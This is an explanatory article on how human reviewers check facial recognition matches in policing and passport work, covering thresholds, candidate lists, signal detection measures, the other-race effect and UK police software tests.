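# Whether Reviewers' Own Biases Undermine Human Supervision of Biometric Identification

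## How people review biometric matches, and what their review is for

Biometric identification establishes who someone is from a bodily or behavioural trait, such as a face, a fingerprint, an iris or a voice. Software does most of the comparing. Police forces, border agencies and passport offices then often have a person check the software's answer before anyone acts on it, and some laws and codes of practice require this. A *reviewer* is anyone who does this checking, whatever their training. Some reviewers are facial examiners, who have learned to compare faces feature by feature, usually for forensic work. Others are super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise or match faces. Many are neither. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues point out in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) that many organisations give the task to staff with no formal training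 in comparing faces.

Reviewers have their own biases, and critics have asked whether a biased reviewer can correct a system's mistakes or only adds a second source of error. The answer depends on the kind of bias, where in the process it occurs, and whose face the reviewer is examining.

Most of the evidence concerns faces and fingerprints. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020), the report of an expert workshop in Sydney, describes faces as especially well studied compared with other biometrics. People have no natural ability to compare fingerprints or irises, so organisations had to train reviewers for that work, but they have tended to assume that anyone can compare two faces. That assumption is right for the faces of friends and colleagues, but not for those of strangers. The psychologist Rob Jenkins showed volunteers an array of face photographs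 and asked how many people were in it. Their average answer was seven, although there were only two, and colleagues of those two people all answered correctly.

### From two images to a candidate list

Face recognition software compares two images by turning each face into a template, a string of numbers, and computing a similarity score from the two templates. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system reports a match. A false match is a reported match between two different people. The system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy, according to *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST (Grother, 2026). A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

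Different algorithms score matches on different scales, so a reviewer who sees only the score learns very little from it. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair 6803.72 and another scored it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because with either algorithm fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score so high.

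Checking a traveller against a passport is a one-to-one comparison. Searching a database is one-to-many, so the small risk of a false match in each comparison adds up. Suppose a system's threshold allows a false match in one of every million comparisons between strangers. That risk hardly matters at a passport gate. But the UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, and searching all of them at that threshold would bring up sixteen or seventeen strangers on average. Searches therefore need a higher threshold than one-to-one checks to give the same protection against false matches.

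A search usually returns a candidate list of the most similar stored people, ranked by similarity. In Grother's worked example, the list has eight faces, with scores of 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. Under an "investigation" policy, the threshold is zero and a reviewer looks at all eight. With a threshold of 3.0, only the top face remains, because the second scored 2.998. An owner may also run the system "lights out", accepting its top result without review.

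With a threshold of zero, the search returns eight faces even when the wanted person has no photograph in the database and all eight belong to other people. Lists can also be longer. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test of software for UK police searches, assumed up to 200 candidates for a search made after a crime, though lists in practice may be shorter, and up to six for a search that an officer makes on the spot with a phone.

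### One match, from image to arrest

When a shop's camera has recorded a robbery, an investigator has to decide *whom to search for* before any software runs, by identifying the suspect in the footage and choosing a frame good enough to submit. That frame becomes the probe image. A poor probe image lowers the chance of finding the right person and can also yield a convincing wrong candidate. Grother gives an example in which a face image of 32 by 24 pixels produces a high score against a different person. British police search a database of photographs taken on arrest, so only people whom police have arrested can appear on the list of candidates.

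The image then goes to a trained reviewer, who examines the returned faces and decides whether the match is right. *Police use of facial recognition*, a UK government guide, describes this sequence. British forces carry out over 25,000 such searches a month, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. If the reviewer believes that one of the faces is the suspect's, the case passes to an investigating officer, who makes further checks and decides whether to act. At this stage the match is only a lead and does not prove who committed the robbery.

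Officers do not always treat a biometric match as only a lead. In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. His lawsuit accuses the detective of relying on the match alone, although department policy allowed its use only as a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in November 2026 and held that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

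In the same month, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence, not evidence. Its inspectors also found users submitting blurred probe images and images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

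In retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored photographs just described, several people make these decisions, perhaps over several days. Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police have told the system to look for, and one officer on the street does much of the work. According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, the officer who receives an alert decides whether it is reasonable, then whether to engage with the person, and then what action to take.

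### What the review is meant to provide

The obvious purpose of review is to catch errors. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, which White, Towler and colleagues submitted as written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in 2021, argued that the technology is not accurate enough in criminal investigations to justify high confidence in its candidates, so a person has to choose among them. The software has improved a good deal since then, but a reviewer can still notice details that an algorithm may ignore, such as a scar or a tattoo.

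Review is also supposed to bring in context. A camera image and a score don't show whether the candidate was abroad on the day of the robbery, but an investigating officer can find out. Review is also meant to make an identifiable person responsible for the decision. The UK government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* states that the algorithm makes no decisions. American police similarly assure the public that a human in the loop is responsible for whatever leads to an arrest. The campaign site Privacy SOS objects that police and vendors use this human involvement as an excuse for not telling defendants about the search.

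These purposes sometimes conflict. A reviewer who approves every candidate makes someone accountable for the decision but catches no errors. Facts that help an officer decide whether to act, such as a previous conviction or an address near the crime, can also bias the judgement of whether two faces match. Calling the match only a lead does not help much either. White and colleagues warned that an early mistake in an investigation can bias how investigators interpret later evidence and so lead to a wrongful arrest.

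### The objection that people are biased too

A "human in the loop" is a person who oversees an automated system and can intervene in its decisions. By 2020 technology companies were recommending this as a safeguard, partly because studies had found that face software worked less well for some demographic groups. *A Human in the Loop is Not Enough*, a position paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2020), argued that there was little empirical evidence that this worked. Samadi also questioned the idea in Georgia Tech's *Facial Recognition Software Needs Human Subject Experiments*, asking "how can you resolve an issue of bias with a human?" People recognise faces of their own race better than those of other races, so the paper warned that adding a person "might exacerbate fairness issues".

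The running example is the door of an office building. The system admits anyone whose face matches a stored photograph, and a human decides only when it finds no match. The reviewer therefore never sees a false match and cannot stop an intruder the system has let in. Any bias the reviewer has affects the people the system failed to recognise. If the system fails more often with darker-skinned women, they also face the reviewer more often, and the two biases compound. A rule that sent every reported match to a reviewer would expose a different set of people to the reviewer's bias.

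The objection was originally presented as a conjecture. Samadi had tried to test it by showing 300 online workers pairs of faces along with the software's scores. She expected the workers to treat lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people differently, but the results were very different from what she expected. The team could not tell whether participants had misunderstood the study or behaved in a biased way, and decided not to publish.

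The position paper lists reasons why such experiments mislead. Researchers use photographs of celebrities or politicians, or images much cleaner than those a real system receives. They recruit students and online workers in place of guards and police officers. Nobody's job or safety depends on the answer. The paper also reports that even minor changes to the interface altered what participants did in its authors' own work.

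### Four kinds of bias

The position paper bases its argument on a single bias, but reviewers are susceptible to at least four, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

*Prejudice* is a negative attitude or stereotype about a group. For example, a prejudiced reviewer may think of young Black men as likely robbers and so accept a weaker resemblance when the candidate is a young Black man. The *other-race effect* is lower accuracy with faces from racial groups other than one's own. White and colleagues reported in 2020 that the leading explanation is that people grow up seeing fewer of those faces. A reviewer who has lived almost entirely among white people may find two East Asian strangers harder to tell apart without being hostile to either.

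*Contextual bias* is a change in a comparison caused by irrelevant information. For example, the same two photographs look more alike to a reviewer who has just read that the candidate has a conviction for robbery. *Automation bias* is excessive reliance on a system's answer, score or ranking. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, had people compare faces with the help of a simulated recognition system and made it err only on pairs that nearly everyone found easy. Participants still often accepted its errors. They also overruled many of its correct answers.

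One way to keep the four apart is to ask what would happen if someone covered part of the screen. Hiding the criminal record removes that source of contextual bias. Hiding the score and the ranking leaves the reviewer with much less to defer to. Neither step affects prejudice or the other-race effect, because the reviewer must still examine the face, which roughly shows what group the person belongs to.

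### Seeing worse and demanding less

A reviewer who wrongly declares too many matches may be poor at telling faces apart, or may accept too little resemblance as a match. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two explanations, starting from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same person". The false alarm rate is the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same person".

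The theory supposes that every pair gives the reviewer some impression of resemblance. Impressions from same-person pairs form one bell curve and those from different-person pairs another, lower on the scale, and the two overlap. The reviewer says "same person" whenever the impression passes some cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

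d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84, and 20% becomes about −0.84. A reviewer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 1.68 (0.84 + 0.84) and a c of 0, which means the reviewer leans neither way. Lenient reviewers have a negative c, and strict reviewers have a positive one.

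Now let the same reviewer become lenient without seeing any better or worse. If hits rise to 90% while d′ stays at 1.68, false alarms have to rise to about 34%. A different reviewer could reach the same 34% with a neutral criterion and poorer eyes for faces:

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Demands less | 90% | 34% | 1.68 | −0.44 |
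| Sees worse | 66% | 34% | 0.80 | 0 |

The last two reviewers are equally likely to wrongly match an innocent candidate. Yet an instruction to demand more resemblance would return the lenient reviewer to the original error rates, while the weaker reviewer would avoid false alarms only by missing more matches. Simple accuracy scores can hide an increase in false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, the lenient reviewer gets 78% right, barely below the original 80%, although false alarms have risen by more than two thirds. False alarms count for more on candidate lists than on such a test because most of the faces listed belong to the wrong people.

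The other-race effect would probably mainly lower d′, while prejudice, a criminal record in the file or a high score on the screen would probably mainly lower c. The division is not strict, because a reviewer who trusts the system may look less carefully, which would lower d′ as well as c.

Researchers often ask reviewers how certain they are. Edakoth and colleagues had volunteers rate each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same, and for their main results counted "not sure" as "different". Moving that cut-off along the scale shows how the results would change under a stricter or more lenient reading of the same answers. Each volunteer saw only twelve pairs, and the formulas fail for anyone who makes no false alarms, because z has no finite value at zero. The researchers therefore calculated d′ and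 c for whole groups, so an employer could not use these figures to judge how good any one reviewer is.

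## How many false matches reviewers catch, and what bias does to the total

Bias can undermine human review only if reviewers catch some false matches. Edakoth and colleagues measured how many they catch by showing false matches from current commercial software to 801 volunteers, who received no training in comparing faces.

### Untrained reviewers and commercial software

The team started with 2,290 passport-style photographs of 2,087 people and compared them using four commercial algorithms. It set four thresholds for each algorithm. From loosest to strictest, they produce one false match in every thousand, ten thousand, hundred thousand and million comparisons between different people.

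These thresholds divide the high-scoring pairs of strangers into three bands. Pairs in the lowest band count as matches only at the loosest threshold, while pairs in the highest band pass every threshold except the strictest. The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, which gave nine false matches for each algorithm. They added the three lowest-scoring true matches that passed the strictest threshold. Each volunteer judged the twelve pairs from one algorithm on a tablet, with no time limit. The screen did not show the algorithm's decision, because seeing it can sway a reviewer.

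Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lower band and 21% of those in the higher band, so they caught nearly four in five even among the closest lookalikes. They did worse with true matches, confirming only 67%.

| Band (chance that two strangers score this high) | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Medium (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
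| Higher (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The 10% for the medium band follows from its d′ and c. At the highest setting, detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, while acceptance more than doubled. The researchers mistakenly write in their discussion that detection "dropped by more than half".

Harder faces are enough to explain the falling values of c, without the greater leniency that Edakoth and colleagues infer from them. The same true matches serve for all three bands, so the hit rate is 67% in every row. When hits stay fixed, a rise in false alarms automatically lowers both d′ and c, and it lowers c by half as much. Here d′ fell by 0.57 and c by 0.28. The pairs also came in random order, with nothing to tell volunteers which band they were looking at. It would be easy to mistake harder faces for leniency when comparing a reviewer's criterion across racial groups, if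 the false matches in one group happened to be closer lookalikes.

The experiment was harder than ordinary review in some ways and easier in others. The researchers picked the most confusing false matches in each band and the least obvious true ones, so the 67% applies to difficult cases and is a poor guide to how often reviewers reject true matches in general. Nine of the twelve pairs showed different people, which may also have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". But every photograph was sharp, well lit and taken from the front, while police often work from much worse images. Volunteers also judged one pair at a time instead of a candidate list, though the team expects that people reviewing lists would get worse at stricter settings too.

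Of the volunteers, 349 were Black, 250 were white and 201 gave another race. The researchers collected this information to check that the sample was balanced, but they did not break down results by the race of the reviewers or the faces. The study therefore shows that review can protect people from false matches, but not whether it protects some groups better than others.

### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder lookalikes

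Raising a threshold removes the false matches with the lowest scores and leaves the pairs that the software rates as most alike. People and software don't rely on exactly the same features, but the features overlap enough that those pairs usually also look more alike to people. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) predicted in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that false matches at secure settings would be rare but much harder for people to detect, because the two people would probably share conspicuous features.

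Barragan and colleagues contrasted false matches with the opposite error, in which software fails to match two images of the same person. That often happens because of a poor image, an injury or a face mask, and a person can see at once that someone is wearing a mask. They suspected that earlier studies had found people and algorithms to work well together mainly because people had corrected these errors. If so, those studies are little help in judging whether a reviewer can save an innocent person from a false match.

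The pairs in Edakoth and colleagues' higher band were difficult even by the standards of face-matching tests. The d′ was 1.24, compared with 1.64 to 1.75 on the short versions of the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test. The makers of that test had used an older algorithm and then human judgement to find confusing pairs. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), the average person gets 10–30% of judgements about unfamiliar faces wrong, depending on the test, but some people barely do better than chance and others are almost perfect.

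If police loosened their thresholds to make reviewers' work easier, reviewers would catch a larger share of the false matches but accept far more of them in total. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons between strangers. At the loosest of the four thresholds it reports 1,000 false matches: 900 in the lower band, 90 in the medium band, nine in the higher band and one that scores above all three. If reviewers accept them at the measured rates, about 88 of the first 999 get through. With a threshold of one in a hundred thousand, the system reports only ten false matches, and reviewers accept about two of the nine in the higher band. Nobody tested pairs like the tenth, but even if reviewers always accepted it, the total would be three. The strict setting also missed few true matches on these good photographs, since each algorithm missed no more than about 1% at any of the settings.

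The choice of algorithm also mattered. All four had comparable accuracy, but the published values of d′ and c imply that volunteers in the higher band accepted about 29% of the false matches from one algorithm, 24% from another and 17% from each of the other two. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that before buying an algorithm, agencies should consider how well reviewers can catch its errors. That seems sensible, but each of these percentages is based on three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each set, so some pairs were almost certainly harder than others. It is much less certain that the algorithm with the worst result would keep producing such hard pairs.

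A larger database also produces closer lookalikes, because it contains more strangers. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects witnesses. Their 104 student participants learned a man's face by sorting photographs, took a short break and then viewed a line-up of six faces, one at a time. In some line-ups, the man was replaced by the stranger whom an algorithm had ranked as most similar to him in a database. Participants picked this lookalike 8% of the time when the database held 500 photographs, 9% when it held 5,000 and 20% when it held 24,000.

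Participants worked from memory, whereas a reviewer has both images on the screen, so these percentages don't carry over to review. But reviewers still face closer lookalikes as a database grows. The algorithm's average similarity score between the man and his closest lookalike rose from 0.18 to 0.25 and then to 0.41 as the database grew. Edakoth and colleagues drew lookalikes from only about 2,000 people, a tiny number compared with the UK's Police National Database. Reviewers of police searches may therefore face harder comparisons than those in either experiment.

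### Passport officers and candidate lists

Before these studies, the standard evidence on reviewers came from the Australian passport office, which searches its records for people who already hold a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated the task with real passport photographs. Software searched a database of more than a million images and returned the eight faces most similar to each applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar stranger with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had to say whether the applicant was in the list and, if so, which face was theirs.

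In the first experiment, students had no time limit but still gave the wrong answer for 55% of the adult applicants. They did even worse with adolescents and children. The second experiment allowed 18 seconds for each list and included 24 passport officers, who checked about 60 such lists a day at work. Across all ages, the officers were right 48.1% of the time and untrained people 47.6%. Officers with more years in the job were no more accurate. With so few officers, the experiment could have missed an advantage of a few percentage points, but not one as large as that of the specialist facial examiners (69%) or super-recognisers (76%) in Towler, Dunn and colleagues' *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023).

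In some errors, reviewers overlooked an applicant who was on the list. In others, they chose the wrong face, whether or not the applicant was on the list. Only the second kind could make a stranger a suspect, so an error rate above 50% does not mean that more than half of the decisions implicated an innocent person.

Part of the gap between these results and those of Edakoth and colleagues comes from the photographs, since the adult applicants' two pictures were almost ten years apart on average. The list also contributes, because eight faces give a reviewer eight chances to make a mistake. If a reviewer has an 8.5% chance of accepting any one stranger and judges each face independently, the chance of correctly rejecting all eight is 0.915⁸, or about 49%. If the chance of accepting each stranger is 21%, it falls to 15%. These figures are too low, because real reviewers compare the candidates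 with one another and the lower-ranked faces are usually less similar, but they show how a modest error rate for pairs can become a high one for lists.

The passport results may still hold even though face recognition has improved a great deal since 2015. Better software is more likely to put the right person on the list, but it also finds strangers who look more like that person. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment by Clothier and colleagues in which reviewers did worse with lists from newer algorithms than with lists from older ones, both when the right person was present and when nobody on the list matched. They also describe work by Heyer and colleagues, who gave lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces to face examiners employed by the Australian government and found that longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer hits. When Michigan State Police searched for the man later wrongly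 identified as Robert Williams, the list had 243 faces, and the examiner chose the ninth.

How often the right answer is "match" also affects accuracy. White and colleagues put the applicant on half of the lists, but by one estimate only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. White and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people checking identities noticed a mismatch less often when only 10% of the pairs were mismatches. In Edakoth and colleagues' study, three quarters of the volunteers' pairs were false matches. An officer who almost always receives correct alerts may be less likely to notice a wrong one than the volunteers' 79% suggests.

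### What remains after review

To see what bias does to the final number of errors, multiply two quantities for each group of people:

false matches remaining = false matches from the system × share that reviewers accept

Suppose a system makes the same number of comparisons for groups A and B, and produces 10 false matches in group A and 50 in group B. Reviewers are also less reliable with group B, so they accept 20% of its false matches, compared with 10% of those in group A. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

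| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches from the system | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Share that reviewers accept | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| False matches remaining | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Review helps both groups by catching nine false matches in group A and 40 in group B. The difference between the groups shrinks from 40 false matches to nine, but group B goes from having five times as many false matches as group A to having ten times as many.

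As the last column shows, the final ratio is the system's ratio multiplied by the reviewers' ratio, here 5 × 2. Reviewers who accepted 10% of the false matches in both groups would leave one in group A and five in group B, so the ratio would still be five. Even-handed reviewers therefore cannot reduce the ratio. To do that, they would have to catch a larger share of the false matches in group B than in group A.

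Bot Mutiny reports that the police inspectorate for England and Wales concluded in November 2026 that the algorithm for retrospective searches is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects. By this finding, reviewers start with unequal numbers of false matches across groups. They may also accept those matches at unequal rates, and the other-race effect is one reason to expect this.

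The two quantities can also depend on each other. According to Argueta and colleagues, accuracy depends most on how many people in the database share the demographic group of the person in the probe image. Doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. A group with many photographs in a police database may therefore have both more false matches and more convincing ones. Even reviewers with no racial bias would then accept a larger share of that group's false matches.

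White and colleagues may have seen this effect in their second experiment. Participants correctly judged 52% of the non-white applicants and 48% of the white ones, the opposite of what the team expected from earlier research on the other-race effect. About three quarters of Australian passport holders were white, so the software had far more white faces to search and may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants. The researchers offered this only as a possible explanation and had not designed the experiment to test it. In a police database, the same effect could lead to more errors for whichever group the police arrest most.

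### Applying the calculation to live alerts

London's Metropolitan Police has published figures that illustrate the calculation but are too small to support firm conclusions. Its live facial recognition system scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and falsely flagged ten people, eight of whom were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested no one. The force's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (2026), reports 12 false alerts in a year, also with no arrests.

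Officers arrested no one over these false matches, but they stopped the person in six out of ten. Whether they "accepted" those six depends on whether a stop counts as acceptance, since an officer may stop someone to check a doubtful alert. An innocent person may not care much about that distinction. Shaun Thompson, whom the system wrongly flagged in February 2024, described being stopped as "intimidating" and "aggressive".

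The BBC's figures don't show how many of the six people officers stopped were Black, so they also leave unclear whether officers widened or narrowed the racial gap. If four were Black, officers stopped half of the Black people whom the system wrongly flagged and both of the others, and the ratio of Black people to others fell from four to two. If all six were Black, the ratio became infinite, so a change in two decisions would reverse the conclusion.

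The force said that the demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was depends on the racial make-up of the people who walked past the cameras. If the system was equally likely to flag anyone and half of the passers-by were Black, there would be about a 5% chance of eight or more Black people among ten false alerts. If a third were Black, the chance would be about 0.3%. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, since passers-by can only trigger an alert by resembling someone on it.

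### Judging whether bias undermines review

In the invented example, the biased reviewers reduce false matches from 60 to 11, but they make an unfair system more unfair by raising the ratio between the two groups' risks. Abolishing review would be a poor response to that unfairness. It would bring the ratio back down to five but add 49 false matches, 40 of them in group B.

A more useful comparison is with reviewers who are equally reliable with both groups. If they accepted 10% of the false matches in each group, six would remain instead of 11. Unequal review therefore causes five extra errors, all in group B. By this measure, bias can undermine review considerably, even though review still does far more good than harm.

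The calculation assumes that a reviewer can only reject what the system has reported. This holds for a live alert, where the worst a reviewer can do is let a false match through. But in a police search with a threshold of zero, every stranger on the candidate list is a possible false match, and the reviewer may choose someone whom a stricter threshold would have excluded. Review could then produce more errors in both groups than an automatic system at that stricter threshold.

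Reviewers can also wrongly reject true matches. A reviewer who rejected everything would leave no false matches and no disparity, but would make the system useless. A reviewer who tries to correct a bias by becoming stricter with group B causes a milder form of this problem. Suppose this reviewer has a d′ of 1.68 for group B, accepting 20% of its false matches and confirming 80% of its true ones. Demanding more resemblance can bring the 20% down to 10%, but at the same d′ the share of true matches confirmed falls to about 66%. In the example, that saves five people in group B from a false match. If there are also 100 true matches in group B, the reviewer now wrongly rejects about 34 of them instead of 20.

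Who is harmed by those extra rejections depends on what the system is for. In a robbery investigation, an offender may go free and the victim may never learn who did it. At a passport gate, the reviewer wrongly rejects genuine travellers from group B, the group the stricter standard was supposed to protect.

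## Difficulty in telling apart faces of other racial groups

If reviewers accept a larger share of one group's false matches than of another's, they multiply any inequality already present in the software's results. The other-race effect could lead them to do this even if they feel no hostility toward either group.

### How large the effect is

Most research on the effect tests memory. Participants study a set of faces and later have to recognize them among new ones. In 2022, Lee and Penrod pooled this research in a meta-analysis of 747 effect sizes from 24,937 participants. *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect*, a critical review by Töredi, Mansour and colleagues, reports that Lee and Penrod found a moderate effect, about as large as the one Meissner and Brigham had found in 2001.

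Meissner and Brigham found that people were 1.38 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it belonged to their own race, and 1.5 times as likely to mistake a stranger's face for one they had seen if the stranger belonged to another race. Someone who makes this mistake with 10% of strangers of their own race would make it with about 15% of strangers of another race.

Lee and Penrod found that people were worse at telling other-race faces apart (lower sensitivity) and needed less evidence before saying they recognized one (a more lenient criterion). If the same holds for reviewers, telling them to demand more resemblance would address their leniency but not their difficulty telling the faces apart.

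The effect also varies with the race of the viewer and of the face. White participants show a larger effect than non-white participants, and Meissner and Brigham traced the gap between white and Black participants mainly to white participants' false alarms. When Lee and Penrod analysed each group separately, only Asian participants differed reliably from white ones. Black and Asian participants each had more trouble with the other group's faces than with white faces. A Black reviewer may therefore be no better than a white one at checking a match between two Asian men.

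About 59% of the research in Lee and Penrod's meta-analysis used white participants, so its average describes white people better than other groups. It may still be a reasonable guide to British policing. Töredi and colleagues cite a 2021 figure that 85% of Metropolitan Police officers were white. When such a force searches for a Black or Asian suspect, the reviewer is most likely white, and memory research finds many false alarms when white people try to recognise Black or Asian faces.

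### Experience and social categories

Psychologists have two main explanations for this difficulty. One, the *perceptual expertise* hypothesis, is that people learn which features distinguish the faces they see most often. Those features may be less useful for telling apart members of another group, and someone who rarely meets that group has had little chance to learn better ones.

The *social-cognitive* hypothesis attributes the difference to attention. People tend to notice only an outsider's category, such as "young Asian man", whereas they look at a member of their own group as an individual. On this account, observers could distinguish other-race faces much better than they do, but usually have no reason to try.

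Töredi and colleagues cite experiments for and against both hypotheses. Some researchers have combined the hypotheses in the categorisation-individuation model, in which experience helps only people who are motivated to use it. The evidence for this model is also mixed.

Both explanations fit the weaker effect in non-white participants. A member of a small minority sees majority faces all the time and often has to deal with majority members who hold authority. Most white people in a mostly white country lack both practice with minority faces and the need to tell them apart. Töredi and colleagues argue that minority status may explain why many studies of non-white participants find no other-race effect.

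If people confuse faces of other racial groups only because they pay too little attention to them as individuals, the effect should shrink when a reviewer carefully compares two photographs, since the job requires treating each face as an individual. Careful attention will help less if the cause is lack of practice, because the reviewer does not know where to look.

Three meta-analyses found that people with more interracial contact show a smaller other-race effect, but contact explains only about 2% of the variation (a correlation of roughly 0.14). Practice therefore can't simply be a matter of how many people of another race someone knows. All three covered only adults, so they don't show whether contact in childhood matters more. Either way, a police force would learn very little about a reviewer's accuracy by asking how diverse their friends are.

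### Comparing photographs side by side

Figures from memory research may exaggerate the difficulty reviewers have in telling apart faces of other racial groups, because reviewers compare faces side by side. Lee and Penrod found that the size of the effect depended partly on the delay between seeing a face and being tested on it, and reviewers have no such delay.

Matching experiments are easy to misread unless they include faces and observers from both racial groups. Suppose white observers get 80% of white pairs and 70% of Black pairs right. If Black observers get 70% of white pairs and 80% of Black pairs right, the results show an other-race effect. But if Black observers get the same scores as white observers, the researchers picked harder Black pairs. Researchers who test only white observers cannot tell which explanation is correct. A similar difference in difficulty may explain the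 unexpected result for non-white applicants in White and colleagues' passport experiment.

Ritchie, Cartledge and Kramer (2023), in *Investigating the other race effect*, criticised several earlier matching studies for leaving out one of the groups. They tested Black and white participants on Black and white faces and found only partial support for an other-race effect in matching, describing the effect in their human data as "not robust or compelling". This result is the most direct reason to doubt that the memory figures apply to reviewers.

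*Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (Jeckeln, Yavuzcan and colleagues, 2023) also tested both groups, with 54 Black and 51 white participants. It measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a participant rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1.

| Participants | Black pairs (median AUC) | White pairs (median AUC) |
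|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.64 | 0.60 |

White participants did slightly better with Black faces, if anything, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, these scores correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 1.24 for even the hardest pairs that Edakoth and colleagues gave their volunteers.

This is not evidence against the other-race effect, because the researchers deliberately chose face pairs that were about equally difficult for both groups of participants and both groups of faces. They tested 83 pairs on 37 people and kept the 20 that people most often got wrong with confidence. They wanted a fair and very hard test for comparing people with software, but their selection removed the difference that a study of the other-race effect would look for. AUC also does not measure the criterion (how readily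 participants declare a match), so it would not reveal participants who were more lenient with one group.

The evidence for a large other-race effect is therefore much weaker for side-by-side matching than for memory. A small effect is still plausible, and even that could matter to people whose faces the software often gets wrong. But the 1.5 figure from memory research has not been measured in reviewers and should not be assumed to apply to them.

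### Facial examiners and super-recognisers

Employing experts may not solve the problem for police forces. Yates, Cavazos and Jeckeln (2024), in *Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers*, tested two groups of forensic professionals against untrained people. Facial examiners did better than untrained people with faces of their own race, but only about as well with faces of another race.

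The examiners lost their advantage over ordinary people when judging faces of another race, although they did no worse than them. That advantage is the reason for employing examiners. A police force that sends every match to an examiner may be giving suspects of the examiner's own race a better check than other suspects.

The result is also a little surprising, because one might expect examiners' feature-by-feature method to work on any face. Much of their skill may come from experience with particular kinds of face. Or perhaps the test restricted their method, because it measured perception in a laboratory and not an examiner's full normal procedure. Jeckeln and colleagues describe a follow-up test in which examiners would use their own laboratory, tools and methods on faces of different races. Until such a test shows otherwise, it would be unwise to assume that training removes the effect.

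The examiners kept their advantage over untrained people in another part of the study, where one person was made up to impersonate another. So they can still be better at rejecting a deceptive resemblance, which a reviewer also has to do with a false match.

The case of super-recognisers is less clear. A super-recogniser could outperform most people on faces of every race and still do noticeably worse with other races than with their own. One who is excellent with white faces but only good with Asian ones would give Asian people a weaker safeguard, even with a high average score. Jeckeln and colleagues proposed their 20 pairs as a suitable test for super-recognisers as well as examiners.

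### What the UK police database test found

Software can also make more false matches in some groups than in others. In Britain, the clearest evidence comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the test and published the results that December.

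The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,914 of the searches, the database held no photograph of the volunteer, so any candidate above the threshold was the wrong person. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of these searches that returned at least one such candidate.

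At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. Other thresholds gave very different results:

| Threshold | True match found (all groups) | False positives: Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
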